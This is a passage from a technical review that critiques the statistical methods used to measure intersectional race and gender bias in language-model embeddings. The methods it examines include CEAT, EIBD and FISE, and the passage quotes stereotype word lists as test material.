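| White and Black names, pleasantness (16 names, 8 words) | 1.18* | 0.41 |
| Mathematics and arts, gender | 1.54* | 1.51* |
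| Science and arts, gender | 0.48 | 1.15* |

The difference between the mathematics and science results reappears in the uncorrected vectors and mostly disappears after whitening. At least part of what May and colleagues attributed to incoherent concepts may therefore come from the geometry of the vectors. Whitening also reveals the association between weapons and unpleasantness, which any sound test should detect, but all three race results lose statistical significance.

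We cannot yet conclude that BERT has no racial bias. Whitening enlarges directions in which the vectors hardly vary, and these may contain mostly noise. It improved BERT's agreement with human judgements on pairs of words, from 0.56 to 0.66 on one benchmark, but lowered it on pairs of sentences, from 0.63 to 0.58. The sentence score matters more for a sentence encoder. Ono and colleagues warn against treating the disappearance of results after whitening as good news, and recommend publishing scores with and without it. They did not test combined groups, so nobody knows whether Tan and Celis's results for Black women would hold after whitening.

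### Layers and pooling

A dimension that dominates similarity scores in one layer may have little effect in another. In the same BERT model, after the top dimension was removed, the remaining dimensions explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in similarity for the starting vectors, but only 4.6 per cent in layer 11. Two researchers who use the same names, templates and formula can therefore get different answers if one takes vectors from the middle of the model and the other from the top.

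Tan and Celis found that the choice between sentence and token vectors can also decide whether a result is significant. Choosing freely among such options produces false positives. Twelve layers, three ways of pooling and a choice between names and phrases give 72 versions of one test. At a threshold of 0.05, an unbiased model would produce between three and four significant results on average, and a researcher needs only one to report bias. Because the versions are closely related, false positives would tend to occur together and could seem to confirm one another. The best protection is to fix the layer and pooling method in advance, and the natural choice is whichever vector the search engine or classifier being studied will use. A researcher with no particular application in mind can report every layer.

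### What a null result can show

May and colleagues warned that a null result does not show that a model is unbiased. A weak test, a bad layer or a dominant dimension can hide a real association, and so can averaging. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proved in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that *d* can be exactly zero even when individual words are biased. For example, if an encoder places half of the Black women's names very close to "angry" and the other half very far from it, the group's average can match that of White women's names.

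Studies of debiasing often overlook the instability of template tests. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) points out that one method, Sent-Debias, was evaluated mainly with SEAT. Scores that are not statistically significant after debiasing are not enough to show that the method reduced bias.

The whitening results give a rough idea of how far to trust significant and null findings. Ono and colleagues ran ten tests on seven models. After whitening, 12 of the 44 significant results lost significance (27 per cent), and 10 of the 26 null results became significant (38 per cent). Both kinds of result were unstable, but null results were more so, as May and colleagues' warning would suggest. A significant score shows that an encoder places two lists of words differently, but not whether the cause is a stereotype, word frequency or a single dominant dimension.

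A null result can be some evidence against a sizeable bias if the same vectors pass an obvious test, such as the one with weapons, and the margin of error is narrow. When the true effect is near zero, the standard error of *d* is about √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of names in each group. With 15 names, the 95 per cent margin is ±0.72, so a score of zero is compatible with a sizeable bias in either direction. Narrowing the margin to ±0.2 would take about 192 names per group.

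### Why combined groups suffer more

Wolfe and Caliskan's list of American first names has only 37 for Black women. Using all of them would give a margin of about ±0.46. BERT keeps only three of them whole, fewer than the minimum of eight words per group that Wolfe and colleagues recommend. Black women's names are also the rarest of the four groups, which adds to the danger from a shared component that varies with frequency.

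Describing people with phrases instead of names avoids the shortage of names but makes sentences longer. "This is a Black woman" adds an adjective to "This is a woman". Selvam and colleagues found on Winogender that an extra adjective can change a score even if it has nothing to do with the bias under test. Adding a neutral adjective, as in "This is a tall woman", would show how much of the difference comes from sentence length alone.

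The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of groups. Two groups allow one comparison, four allow six, and the eight groups formed by four races and two genders allow 28. With a simple correction for multiple tests, the significance threshold drops from 0.01 to 0.0017 for six comparisons and 0.00036 for 28.

The interaction estimate has the widest margin of error because it combines the errors of four group means. With 15 names in each group, the 95 per cent margin is about ±1.0 within-group standard deviations if most of the variation in scores comes from the names. The earlier estimate of −0.8 for BERT-base's sentence vectors is within that margin of zero, so Tan and Celis's data are compatible with race and gender having separate effects that add together.

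### Whether averaging restores reliability

Defenders of association tests can argue that no single template was meant to be conclusive, and that errors cancel over enough templates, words and models. Good evidence supports this. When Selvam and colleagues drew random subsets of BiasNLI's 164 occupations, the scores varied less as the subsets grew. Ono and colleagues cite work by Bommasani, Davis and Cardie in which bias results were fairly stable whether each word's vector came from 20, 50 or 100 sentences. In *BiAxisBias*, rewording changed many individual answers but left the ranking of the eight models mostly unchanged.

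Larger designs have become common. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) creates 54 variants of every prompt. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which asks models to rate places, repeated its tests with reworded prompts and found that the bias did not depend on the original wording. But reversing the scale raised the rate at which GPT-6 Luna refused to rate the intelligence of people in a place from 10 to 61 per cent. An average over wordings can therefore combine very different sets of answers.

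Extra templates cannot make up for a shortage of names. Leaving aside names that behave differently in different templates, the variance of a group's mean score over *n* names and *t* templates is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{name}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{t}$$

If the variance across names and the variance across templates both equal 1 and there are 15 names, going from 8 templates to 800 lowers the variance of the mean from 0.19 to 0.07. Adding more templates cannot bring it below 0.067. When two groups share the same templates, the template variance cancels from the comparison, but the uncertainty about names remains.

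Averaging across templates does not remove an error they all share. All 17 of the templates that Alnegheimish and colleagues tested favoured "he", so their average does too. An average can also hide disagreement between templates. Seshadri and colleagues' four rewordings associate 52.5 per cent of positive traits with men on average, which looks balanced, but the figure is 6 per cent for one rewording and 67 per cent for another.

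Ono and colleagues' data directly test the defenders' reply, because the vectors for the contextual models were already averages over up to 20 sentences per word. On the largest test of White and Black names, all seven models showed a significant racial bias before whitening, with an average *d* of 0.73, which fell to 0.37 after whitening. Six of the seven models still placed White names closer to pleasant words, so the direction of the bias was mostly stable. But one change to the geometry cut its size by about half, and averaging over sentences and models had not revealed this sensitivity.

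## Sampling natural sentences and detecting stereotypes unique to a group

Guo and Caliskan avoided the instability of templates by using sentences that people wrote online. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) pools thousands of WEATs on these sentences into one score. They also developed two methods for identifying an intersectional group's stereotypes from a list of candidate words.

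### How the Contextualized Embedding Association Test works

The sentences come from 500 million comments that people posted on Reddit in 2014. To compare Black women with White men in BERT, a researcher would:

1. Take 12 names for each group, such as Lakisha and Yolanda for Black women and Andrew and Brad for White men, and a list of traits for each group.
2. Collect up to 10,000 comments containing each name and each trait.
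3. Run BERT on the comments and keep the top-layer token vector of the name or trait. If BERT splits the word, keep the vector of its last piece.
4. Pick one vector at random for every name and trait, and calculate an ordinary WEAT effect size from them.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and pool the effect sizes.

The pooling method comes from meta-analysis, the statistics of combining separate studies. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Here each draw takes the place of a study, because the association between a name and a trait may differ from one set of comments to another. The combined effect size (CES) is a weighted average of the *N* separate effect sizes:

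$$\mathrm{CES} = \frac{v_1 d_1 + v_2 d_2 + \dots + v_N d_N}{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_N}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

The between-sample variance measures how much the true effect varies across draws. *V* should be the sampling variance of each effect size, but Guo and Caliskan use the variance of the association scores in the draw, which is in units of cosine similarity. The error makes little difference because the variance of the scores is tiny compared with the between-sample variance, so the weights are almost equal and the CES is close to a plain average.

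### Scores for BERT and GPT-2

Guo and Caliskan ran two versions of every test. Each model got its own random comments in one version, and all four models (ELMo, BERT, GPT and GPT-2) got the same comments in the other. A positive score means the association is in the stereotyped direction.

| Test | BERT, random | BERT, shared | GPT-2, random | GPT-2, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women and White men, traits of each group | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.19 |
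| Black women and White men, emergent traits of Black women | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| White and Black names, pleasantness (32 names a side) | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Men's and women's names, career and family | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

In BERT, Black women's names are clearly closer than White men's names to the traits that students in Ghavami and Peplau's study gave for Black women. GPT-2 shows almost no association or a slight reversal.

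The two versions should agree much better than they do. An effect size lies between −2 and 2, so the standard deviation of the 10,000 draws cannot exceed 2, and the standard error of their average cannot exceed 0.02. Yet BERT's score for careers falls from 0.92 to 0.41 when the sentences change, although Guo and Caliskan write that the choice between random and fixed sentences makes little difference to the scores. Chance cannot explain a gap of 0.51, so the sentences, or how the researchers prepared them, must differ systematically between the versions.

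### Whether intersectional bias is the strongest

Guo and Caliskan conclude that biases against members of multiple minority groups "have the highest magnitude across all neural language models". Their results for Black women mostly contradict this. With random sentences, BERT's score for gender and careers (0.92) is higher than either score for Black women (0.77 and 0.67). The tests on Black women score higher than every race and gender test in only one of the eight sets of results (four models, two versions each), BERT with shared sentences. They come close in ELMo's random version, with 1.24 and 1.25 against 1.27 for gender and careers. The evidence is stronger for Mexican American women, whose emergent traits give ELMo's highest score for any social group, 1.51.

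Even a consistent ranking would be hard to interpret, because the tests use different attribute words. Words in the race test such as "rainbow" and "poison" are not specific to Black people, so higher scores on traits that students gave for Black women are unsurprising.

Word frequency could also produce some of the score without any stereotype, because it distorts similarities between BERT's vectors. The traits for Black women include "bigbutt", "darkskinned", "unfeminine" and "unrefined", while those for White men include "leader", "rich" and "tall". The stereotyped pairing therefore puts rare names with rare words and common names with common words.

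The tests are especially weak evidence about emergent traits because they are combined contrasts. To show that BERT links "promiscuous" to Black women specifically, a researcher would have to compare their names with those of Black men and White women, but the test doesn't include names from either group.

The paper's appendix has better evidence, comparing all four groups on the same attributes. Guo and Caliskan report pairwise comparisons without calculating interactions, but the earlier conversion from *d* to within-group standard deviations gives rough estimates of them. A negative figure means that Black women's names are further from the row's first attribute than expected from the separate effects of race and gender.

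| Attributes (BERT) | Race gap among men | Race gap among women | Interaction, random sentences | Interaction, shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and unpleasant | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Career and family | 0.16 | 0.22 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Mathematics and arts | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Science and arts | −0.18 | 0.44 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The race gaps in the table come from the random sentences. For careers, the contrast between White men and Black women is the largest of the race and gender comparisons (*d* = 0.90), but almost all of it is a gender effect, and the interaction is close to zero.

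The science result looks more like an intersectional effect. White men's, White women's and Black men's names all lie at about the same distance from the science words, while Black women's names lie clearly nearer to the arts. Both versions of the sentences show this pattern, which neither race nor gender alone would predict. The result is still tentative, because with 12 names per group the 95 per cent margin could be as wide as ±1.1 if most of the variation comes from the names, and because Guo and Caliskan did not match the groups on frequency or word pieces.

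### Why the p-values are so small

Of the 112 p-values in Guo and Caliskan's main table, 100 are below 10⁻³⁰, including one for a score of only −0.05. P-values this small mostly reflect how many draws the researchers chose to make, so they are weaker evidence than they appear.

To get the p-value, they divide the CES by its standard error. With nearly equal weights, the standard error is the standard deviation of the draws divided by the square root of their number:

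$$z = \frac{\mathrm{CES}}{\mathrm{SD}/\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose the average effect size is 0.06, which is negligible, and the standard deviation is 0.5. With 100 draws, *z* is 1.2 and the p-value is 0.23. With 1,000 draws, the p-value is about 0.00015. With 10,000, it is below 10⁻³⁰. The model, the names and the size of the association stay the same, and a researcher can make as many draws as computing time allows.

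Guo and Caliskan reran their tests with 1,000 draws. GPT-2's score for Black women and White men was 0.05, with a p-value of 0.06. With 10,000 draws, the association was weaker, at 0.02, but statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.01.

Five results that were significant with 10,000 draws were not significant with 1,000. Guo and Caliskan's text lists GPT-2's two tests on Mexican American women among the five, but their tables show GPT-2's two tests on Black women instead. They advise adding draws, 500 at a time, when a result is close to the significance threshold. With enough added draws, any average other than exactly zero would become significant.

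Their other argument for the strength of intersectional bias depends on these p-values. They find significant results in the stereotyped direction in 13 of 16 cases for combined groups, 9 of 12 for gender and 8 of 12 for race. Two of the 13 are GPT-2's scores of 0.02. With 1,000 draws, the count for combined groups falls to 11 of 16, or 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent for gender.

The p-value tests only whether the average score would differ from zero if one kept drawing comments about these 12 Black women's names and 12 White men's names indefinitely. All 10,000 draws reuse the same 24 names, so it cannot show whether other names would produce the same result. The 95 per cent margin for a score near zero is about ±0.8 if most of the variation in scores comes from the names, and narrower if most of it comes from the sentences. Resampling the names as well as the comments would show which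 is the case and give an interval far more useful than the p-value.

### Replications and the choice of word piece

In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) reran CEAT along with both versions of SEAT and a fill-in-the-blank test. Their CEAT scores were close to the originals on most tests, and they judged CEAT robust. For Black women and White men, however, BERT's score fell from 0.98 to 0.54, and GPT-2's changed from −0.19 to 0.48.

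They attribute GPT-2's change of sign to the wording of compound traits. They used "fried-chicken" in full, for example, where Guo and Caliskan had shortened it to "chicken". Their own detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. Guo and Caliskan describe keeping the last piece of a split word, whereas Husse and Spitz averaged all the pieces in their main results. They also tried the alternatives:

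| Vector kept | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Average of all pieces | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Last piece | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Whole text | 0.06 | 0.00 |

With the last piece, BERT's score is close to the original 0.98 and GPT-2's is close to zero, as in the original random version. So the replication succeeded once its method matched the original. But the table also shows that an arbitrary technical choice can move BERT's score from 0.17 to 0.89.

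Husse and Spitz write that the choice of word piece does not seem to affect the biases they detect. BERT's score for gender and careers does stay between 0.35 and 0.37, but the choice affects the result of the test on Black women, probably because BERT splits most of their names and keeps most White men's names whole. Five of the 12 Black women's names end in "isha", so some may share a last piece. If so, the high score could partly reflect how BERT represents that ending.

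The result for whole texts matters most for sentence encoders, because a search engine usually compares one vector per text, while CEAT measures the vectors of individual words. When Husse and Spitz used the CLS vector instead, BERT's score for Black women and White men fell almost to zero (0.06). Most of the variation in a comment's vector probably comes from words unrelated to the name. According to Husse and Spitz, CEAT keeps only four words on either side of the name, so the name would affect the vector even less in a full paragraph.

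The result also depends on the sentences used. When Husse and Spitz ran CEAT on templates, BERT's score rose to 1.43. When they replaced the names with group terms in Reddit comments, it fell to 0.30, although those terms included phrases few people use, such as "Kenyan American female" and "Polish American male". SEAT with the same names and traits gave 1.49 with token vectors and −0.53 with sentence vectors. The smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, two newer text generators, scored 0.71 and 0.21 on CEAT.

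Husse and Spitz also found a bug that affects the older template tests. May and colleagues' code passed each sentence to ELMo as one string instead of a list of words, so ELMo processed it letter by letter. Tan and Celis reused the code, including the bug. Fixing it changed ELMo's sentence score for careers and family from −0.38 to 1.38. Because of the bug, ELMo's strange results on White and Black names are poor evidence that its concepts are incoherent.

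Later researchers often keep CEAT's default settings. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) takes 10,000 Reddit sentences for each word, and *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses the original code with its default of 10,000 draws. *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model* (2022) reuses the word lists for Mexican American women and White men to test whether a model associates the less privileged group with coldness and incompetence.

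More recent studies have used CEAT to assess collections of text. *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applies it to teaching materials, and *Invisible Influences* (2026) applies it to a dataset about people with intersecting identities. *Invisible Influences* treats its result as evidence of strong bias in how the dataset links professions to groups. But a CEAT score depends on the encoder as well as the text, so an encoder with stereotypes could give harmless sentences a high score. A researcher would need to run the same encoder on ordinary text for comparison.

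### Whether GPT-2 is less biased

Guo and Caliskan found the most bias in ELMo, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the less that vector reflects general stereotypes. They interpret GPT-2's negative scores as a sign that some test words appear more often in contexts that go against the stereotype.

The ranking could also come from the way CEAT calculates *d*. Each draw uses one sentence per word, so differences between sentences add to the standard deviation in the denominator. Suppose two groups' mean association scores differ by 0.04 and the names' scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.02. The effect size is then 1.41, but it falls to 0.60 if the choice of sentence adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.06. A model whose vectors change more with context would therefore get a lower score for the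 same average stereotype. Averaging each name's vectors over many sentences before calculating *d* would remove most of this effect.

Ono and colleagues did average the vectors, and they found a significant racial bias in GPT-2 on the test with 32 White and 32 Black names, both before whitening (1.24) and after it (0.57). CEAT's scores for GPT-2 on the same test were −0.19 and 0.09.

Their work also points to another cause of the negative scores. In GPT-2, two random vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.997, so almost all vectors point in nearly the same direction. Before whitening, GPT-2 appeared to associate weapons with pleasantness more than musical instruments, with a *d* of −0.87. Whitening changed this to 1.05 and also turned the scores for gender and mathematics and for gender and science from negative to positive. CEAT gives GPT-2 negative scores on all three tests, so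 distorted geometry is a more likely explanation than Reddit users writing favorably about weapons. Ono and colleagues note that whitening would work with CEAT, but they did not test the combination.

In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) develop a measure that avoids cosine similarity. They give a text generator the prompt "These words are associated:" followed by a name and "and", then record how probable each attribute word is as the next word. They scale these probabilities to add up to one across all the attributes in the test. By this measure, GPT-2 has all ten of the associations that Caliskan and colleagues tested in 2017, whereas CEAT gives it positive scores on only three.

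The perfect result is partly due to Hodel and colleagues adjusting their prompts on GPT-2 using some of the same tests. But they also obtained it with two versions of Mistral, a newer and much larger model, which makes it harder to dismiss. Their tests do not include Black women as a separate group, so it is unclear whether GPT-2's low scores for Black women have the same cause.

### Searching GloVe for a group's stereotypes

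CEAT requires a list of traits to test. Guo and Caliskan designed Intersectional Bias Detection (IBD) and Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection (EIBD) to find such traits automatically. Both methods search GloVe's static embeddings, so their results are not evidence of what BERT has learned. The traits in the BERT tests described above come from the students' lists, not from this search.

IBD works on 98 candidate words. Most are traits that students gave for men, women or American ethnic groups, and 25 are names of insects, such as "weevil", which serve as wrong answers. To find stereotypes of Black women, IBD compares their names with those of other groups defined by race and gender. Each word *w* gets a score for how much closer it is to the names in *A* than to those in *B*:

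$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})}{\mathrm{SD}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{x})}$$

IBD selects a word if its score exceeds a threshold in any one comparison. This is lenient, since a stereotype of all Black people can qualify through the comparison with White men. EIBD is meant to remove such words from IBD's selection. It compares Black names with White names and women's names with men's, and discards any word that scores above the threshold for race or gender alone.

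Guo and Caliskan's examples of stereotypes of Black women are "athletic", "ghetto", "loud", "unintelligent", "unrefined" and nine emergent traits, including "aggressive" and "assertive". These lists match the students' answers word for word. The full output of the search must be different, because IBD misclassified 18 of the 98 words. At best, the published lists show the words it detected correctly and leave out its false positives.

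### What the accuracy figures mean

For Black women, Guo and Caliskan report an accuracy of 81.6 per cent for IBD and 84.7 per cent for EIBD. They compare these with chance rates of 14.3 and 9.2 per cent, which are the proportions of correct answers among the 98 words and so equal the accuracy of a method that always answers "yes". This comparison makes both methods look impressive.

Answering "no" for every word is a much harder baseline to beat, and both methods are less accurate than it. The paper does not report this baseline, but the word counts are enough to calculate it. Of the 98 words, 14 are stereotypes of Black women, so answering "no" is correct for the other 84, or 85.7 per cent. For detecting the nine emergent traits, it is correct 90.8 per cent of the time.

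| Search | Correct traits | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" | Excess of false alarms over correct finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, IBD | 14 | 81.6% | 85.7% | 4 |
| Black women, EIBD | 9 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 6 |
| Mexican American women, IBD | 13 | 82.7% | 86.7% | 4 |
| Mexican American women, EIBD | 6 | 65.3% | 93.9% | 28 |

The last column also follows from the reported accuracy. Rejecting every word produces 14 errors for Black women. Each trait that IBD finds removes one of these errors, and each false alarm adds one. Since IBD makes 18 errors, it must have four more false alarms than correct selections. Even if it found all 14 traits, it would have selected 32 words, more than half of them wrong.

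However, accuracy alone is a poor measure of the method, since a program that always answers "no" can score well without finding any traits. Guo and Caliskan also plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the results change as the threshold moves. The curve sets the share of the correct traits that the method finds against the share of the remaining words that it wrongly selects. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, where the two shares are equal, so a curve well above the diagonal shows that the vectors contain useful information.

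If IBD found 10 of the 14 traits, an accuracy of 81.6 per cent would mean 14 false alarms among the other 84 words. IBD would then select 71 per cent of the correct traits and 17 per cent of the wrong words, which is far better than guessing. GloVe may therefore contain many of these stereotypes even though the accuracy figures do not show it.

The choice of threshold explains why a useful method can have such poor accuracy. Guo and Caliskan choose the point on the curve where the share of correct traits detected exceeds the share of other words wrongly flagged by the widest margin. This rule gives the 14 correct traits the same total weight as the 84 other words, so finding a few more traits can outweigh many false alarms.

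The results also look better than they would on new words, because Guo and Caliskan chose the thresholds using the same 98 words on which they measured accuracy. With only 9 or 14 correct answers, a threshold can easily fit the peculiarities of a few words. A fairer test would set it on half the words and measure performance on the other half. Including insects also makes the task easier, since even a poor method should rule out "mosquito" as a stereotype of Black women. Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that searching GloVe's full vocabulary would be a different problem and would need people to judge the results.

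### A mismatch in the definition of emergent bias

The printed formula for EIBD does not match the description in the text. Let *W*<sub>IB</sub> be the words IBD selects for Black women. Let each *W*<sub>i</sub> contain those that pass the threshold in one comparison by race, and each *W*<sub>j</sub> those that pass it in one comparison by gender. The formula for the emergent traits is

$$W_{\text{EIB}} = \bigcup_i \left(W_{\text{IB}} \setminus W_i\right) \cup \bigcup_j \left(W_{\text{IB}} \setminus W_j\right)$$

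The backslash removes one set from another and the union sign combines the results, so a word stays on the list if it is missing from any one comparison set. According to the text, it should stay only if it is missing from all of them.

Suppose IBD selects "loud", "ghetto" and "promiscuous", and GloVe associates "loud" and "ghetto" with Black people in general but none of the three with women in general. Removing the racial stereotypes leaves only "promiscuous", as the text describes. But the formula also separately removes the gender stereotypes from the original list, which leaves all three words. Combining the two results then restores "loud" and "ghetto".

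Taken literally, the formula removes nothing at all. Its comparisons include each group with itself, for which every score is zero and no word passes the threshold. Removing this empty set leaves IBD's whole selection, and the union then keeps it. An intersection of the set differences, without the self-comparisons, would match the text:

$$W_{\text{EIB}} = W_{\text{IB}} \setminus \left(\bigcup_i W_i \cup \bigcup_j W_j\right)$$

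The difference in reported accuracy between IBD and EIBD does not show which definition the program follows, because the two methods also have different answer keys. Anyone reusing EIBD should check the code before describing its output as emergent. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias mitigation* (2026) notes that researchers still have no commonly agreed measure of intersectional bias in static embeddings, so no standard alternative has replaced EIBD.

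## Mapping traits to groups and asking the model to fill in a blank

IBD and EIBD start with a group and search for its traits, while the Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction procedure (FISE) starts with a trait and assigns it to one of four groups. Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues introduced FISE in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* (2024) for social scientists who want a simple way to measure stereotypes in any collection of text. Other researchers give BERT a sentence with a blank and look at the probability it assigns to different words, instead of comparing vectors.

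### Sorting traits into quadrants

Charlesworth and colleagues took the 50 most positive and 50 most negative personality adjectives from a longer list. For each adjective, FISE calculates the average cosine similarity to 12 words for White people and subtracts the average similarity to 12 words for Black people. It then does the same with words for men and women. These two differences place the trait on a chart with gender on one axis and race on the other. A trait that is closer to the words for White people and for women counts as a trait of White women.

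BERT needs whole sentences, such as "This is a rich Black woman", which state class as well as race and gender. Charlesworth and colleagues calculate a trait's gender score by comparing sentences about men and women of the same race and class, then averaging the differences over both races and both classes. They extract the vectors for the group words from BERT-base in three ways.

| Model and method | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Black women if the axes were unrelated |
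|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% | 16% |
| BERT, top layer, first piece of each word | 26% | 61% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| BERT, top layer, all pieces | 35% | 56% | 2% | 7% | 6% |
| BERT, first four layers, all pieces | 27% | 45% | 9% | 19% | 18% |

Charlesworth and colleagues interpret the first row as intersectional invisibility, with White men dominating the language and Black women almost absent. They describe the static models as consistent with one another. White men do lead in all three, but Black women's share is four times as high in the two models trained on Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia version of GloVe, Black women have more traits than White women and more than twice as many as Black men.

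The last column shows the share of traits that would fall in Black women's quadrant if leaning Black and leaning towards women were independent. It is the product of the shares of traits that lean each way. In the web text, these shares are 11 and 35 per cent, which gives about 4 per cent, and the actual figure is 5 per cent. The BERT results are also within three percentage points of this calculation, so for these models the count for Black women adds little to the separate totals for race and gender. In the Wikipedia models, traits that lean Black also tend to lean towards women, which raises the count.

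### Why White women lead in BERT

Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT is sensitive to unusual combinations of race, gender and class because the sentences state all three together. White women and rich women each combine a powerful group with a less powerful one. Linguists call a category marked when speakers tend to mention it explicitly because it departs from the default. BERT could associate more traits with these groups because they are marked.

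FISE's averaging of scores makes this explanation doubtful. If BERT treated "White woman" as a special pairing, the effect of gender would differ between sentences about White and Black people. FISE averages the two before it places a trait on the chart, so the chart can't show that difference. White women lead because, after averaging, 63 to 67 per cent of traits lean towards women and 72 to 91 per cent lean White.

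A small shift of every word in the same direction could explain these leanings more simply. FISE assigns a trait to women however slightly it leans that way, so such a shift would change the group assigned to many traits. The shift could come from word frequency or from the few dimensions that dominate BERT's vectors.

Two of Charlesworth and colleagues' checks support this. Before comparing the traits' positivity and other qualities, they standardised each axis, which subtracts the average leaning. The percentages they then report for Black women in the GloVe web vectors are consistent with 25 or 27 traits in that quadrant, up from 5. They also found that men and White people dominated to much the same extent when they replaced the adjectives with positive and negative nouns or verbs. They present this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the imbalance is not specific to personality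 traits. Running FISE on words such as "Tuesday" and "table" would settle the question. If most of those words were also assigned to White men in GloVe or White women in BERT, the counts would be poor evidence of stereotypes.

An offset in ordinary text could still reflect real dominance, for example if writers discuss White men more often and in more varied ways. FISE cannot distinguish this from a technical cause. After standardising, the traits in White men's quadrant were typically about five times as common in English as those in Black women's. Charlesworth and colleagues interpret this as powerful groups being associated with everyday words, but common words could also lie close to other common words regardless of meaning.

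The remaining differences in positivity between the race and gender quadrants are small. In the web vectors, 56 per cent of White men's traits were positive, compared with 50 per cent for White women, 48 per cent for Black women and 43 per cent for Black men. In a quadrant of 25 traits, each trait accounts for about four percentage points. The gap by class is much larger, with 78 per cent of traits positive for rich White people and 21 per cent for poor Black people. The race axis also partly measures nationality, because the word list for White people includes terms such as "American".

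### Why crossing two axes misses emergent stereotypes

With static vectors, FISE never represents Black women as a group. It measures whether a trait is closer to words for Black people than to those for White people, and separately whether it is closer to words for women than to those for men. A trait can be closer to both words for Black people and words for women even if the text never applies it to Black women.

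BERT's sentences do describe Black women, but the averaging removes what is particular to them. Writing *s* for a trait's similarity to each group, its leanings towards women and towards Black people are

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{\text{BW}} - s_{\text{BM}}) + (s_{\text{WW}} - s_{\text{WM}})\right]$$

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{\text{BW}} - s_{\text{WW}}) + (s_{\text{BM}} - s_{\text{WM}})\right]$$

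where B and W before the last letter stand for Black and White, and the last letter stands for women or men. Adding any amount to Black women and White men while subtracting it from Black men and White women changes neither leaning. That is exactly the pattern the interaction formula measures, so FISE gives the same result whether the interaction is zero or large. Three invented traits show the consequences.

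| Trait | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | *G* | *R* | Quadrant | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Black women | 0 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Black women | +0.08 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.005 | −0.055 | White women | +0.09 |

Trait A combines a stereotype of Black people with a stereotype of women. Trait B is emergent because the model associates it only with Black women. The mapping places both traits at the same point. It assigns Trait C to White women even though that trait is closest to White men.

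Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing two independent axes may be inappropriate if intersectionality is not additive. They argue that the procedure is a good enough approximation because static and contextual models gave broadly similar results. But FISE removes the interaction between the axes from both kinds of model, so their agreement cannot show that the interaction was unimportant. EIBD has its own problems, but it does start from the names of a combined group. Researchers could fix the BERT version of FISE by reporting the four similarities for each trait before averaging them, since the sentences already contain the information.

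### Checking FISE against the labour market

To validate the procedure, Charlesworth and colleagues applied it to 143 occupations in the GloVe web vectors and compared the results with American employment data from 2022. White men had 59 per cent of occupations in the vectors and 48 per cent in the data. The figures for Black women were 9 and 5 per cent. White women were underrepresented in the vectors, with 20 per cent compared with 37 per cent in the data.

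Quadrants with similar totals can contain different occupations. FISE put 57 per cent of occupations in the right quadrant, which Charlesworth and colleagues report as not significantly different from chance (p = 0.13). Their statistics match a test against 50 per cent, an odd choice when there are four quadrants. Random sorting in the observed proportions would be right about 37 per cent of the time, and assigning every occupation to White men would be right 48 per cent of the time. FISE did better than both, but it beat the second by only nine percentage points.

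Many of the errors involved jobs with a fairly even mix of workers. The vectors associated judges, accountants and bartenders with White men, but between 55 and 59 per cent of the workers in such jobs were women. When Charlesworth and colleagues kept only clear cases, requiring for example that women make up less than 30 or more than 70 per cent of the workforce, accuracy rose to 69 per cent (p = 0.02). The statistics are consistent with 29 correct answers out of 42, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 53 to 82 per cent.

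The check also shares FISE's main weakness. Charlesworth and colleagues classified each occupation by its share of women and, separately, by the gap between its shares of White and Black workers. An occupation could therefore count as Black women's even if all its women were White and all its Black workers were men. This is the mistake Crenshaw identified in the General Motors case. A proper check would use the number of Black women in each occupation. Charlesworth and colleagues also ran the check only on static vectors, so it does not validate the BERT results.

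### Attitudes towards people with twelve attributes

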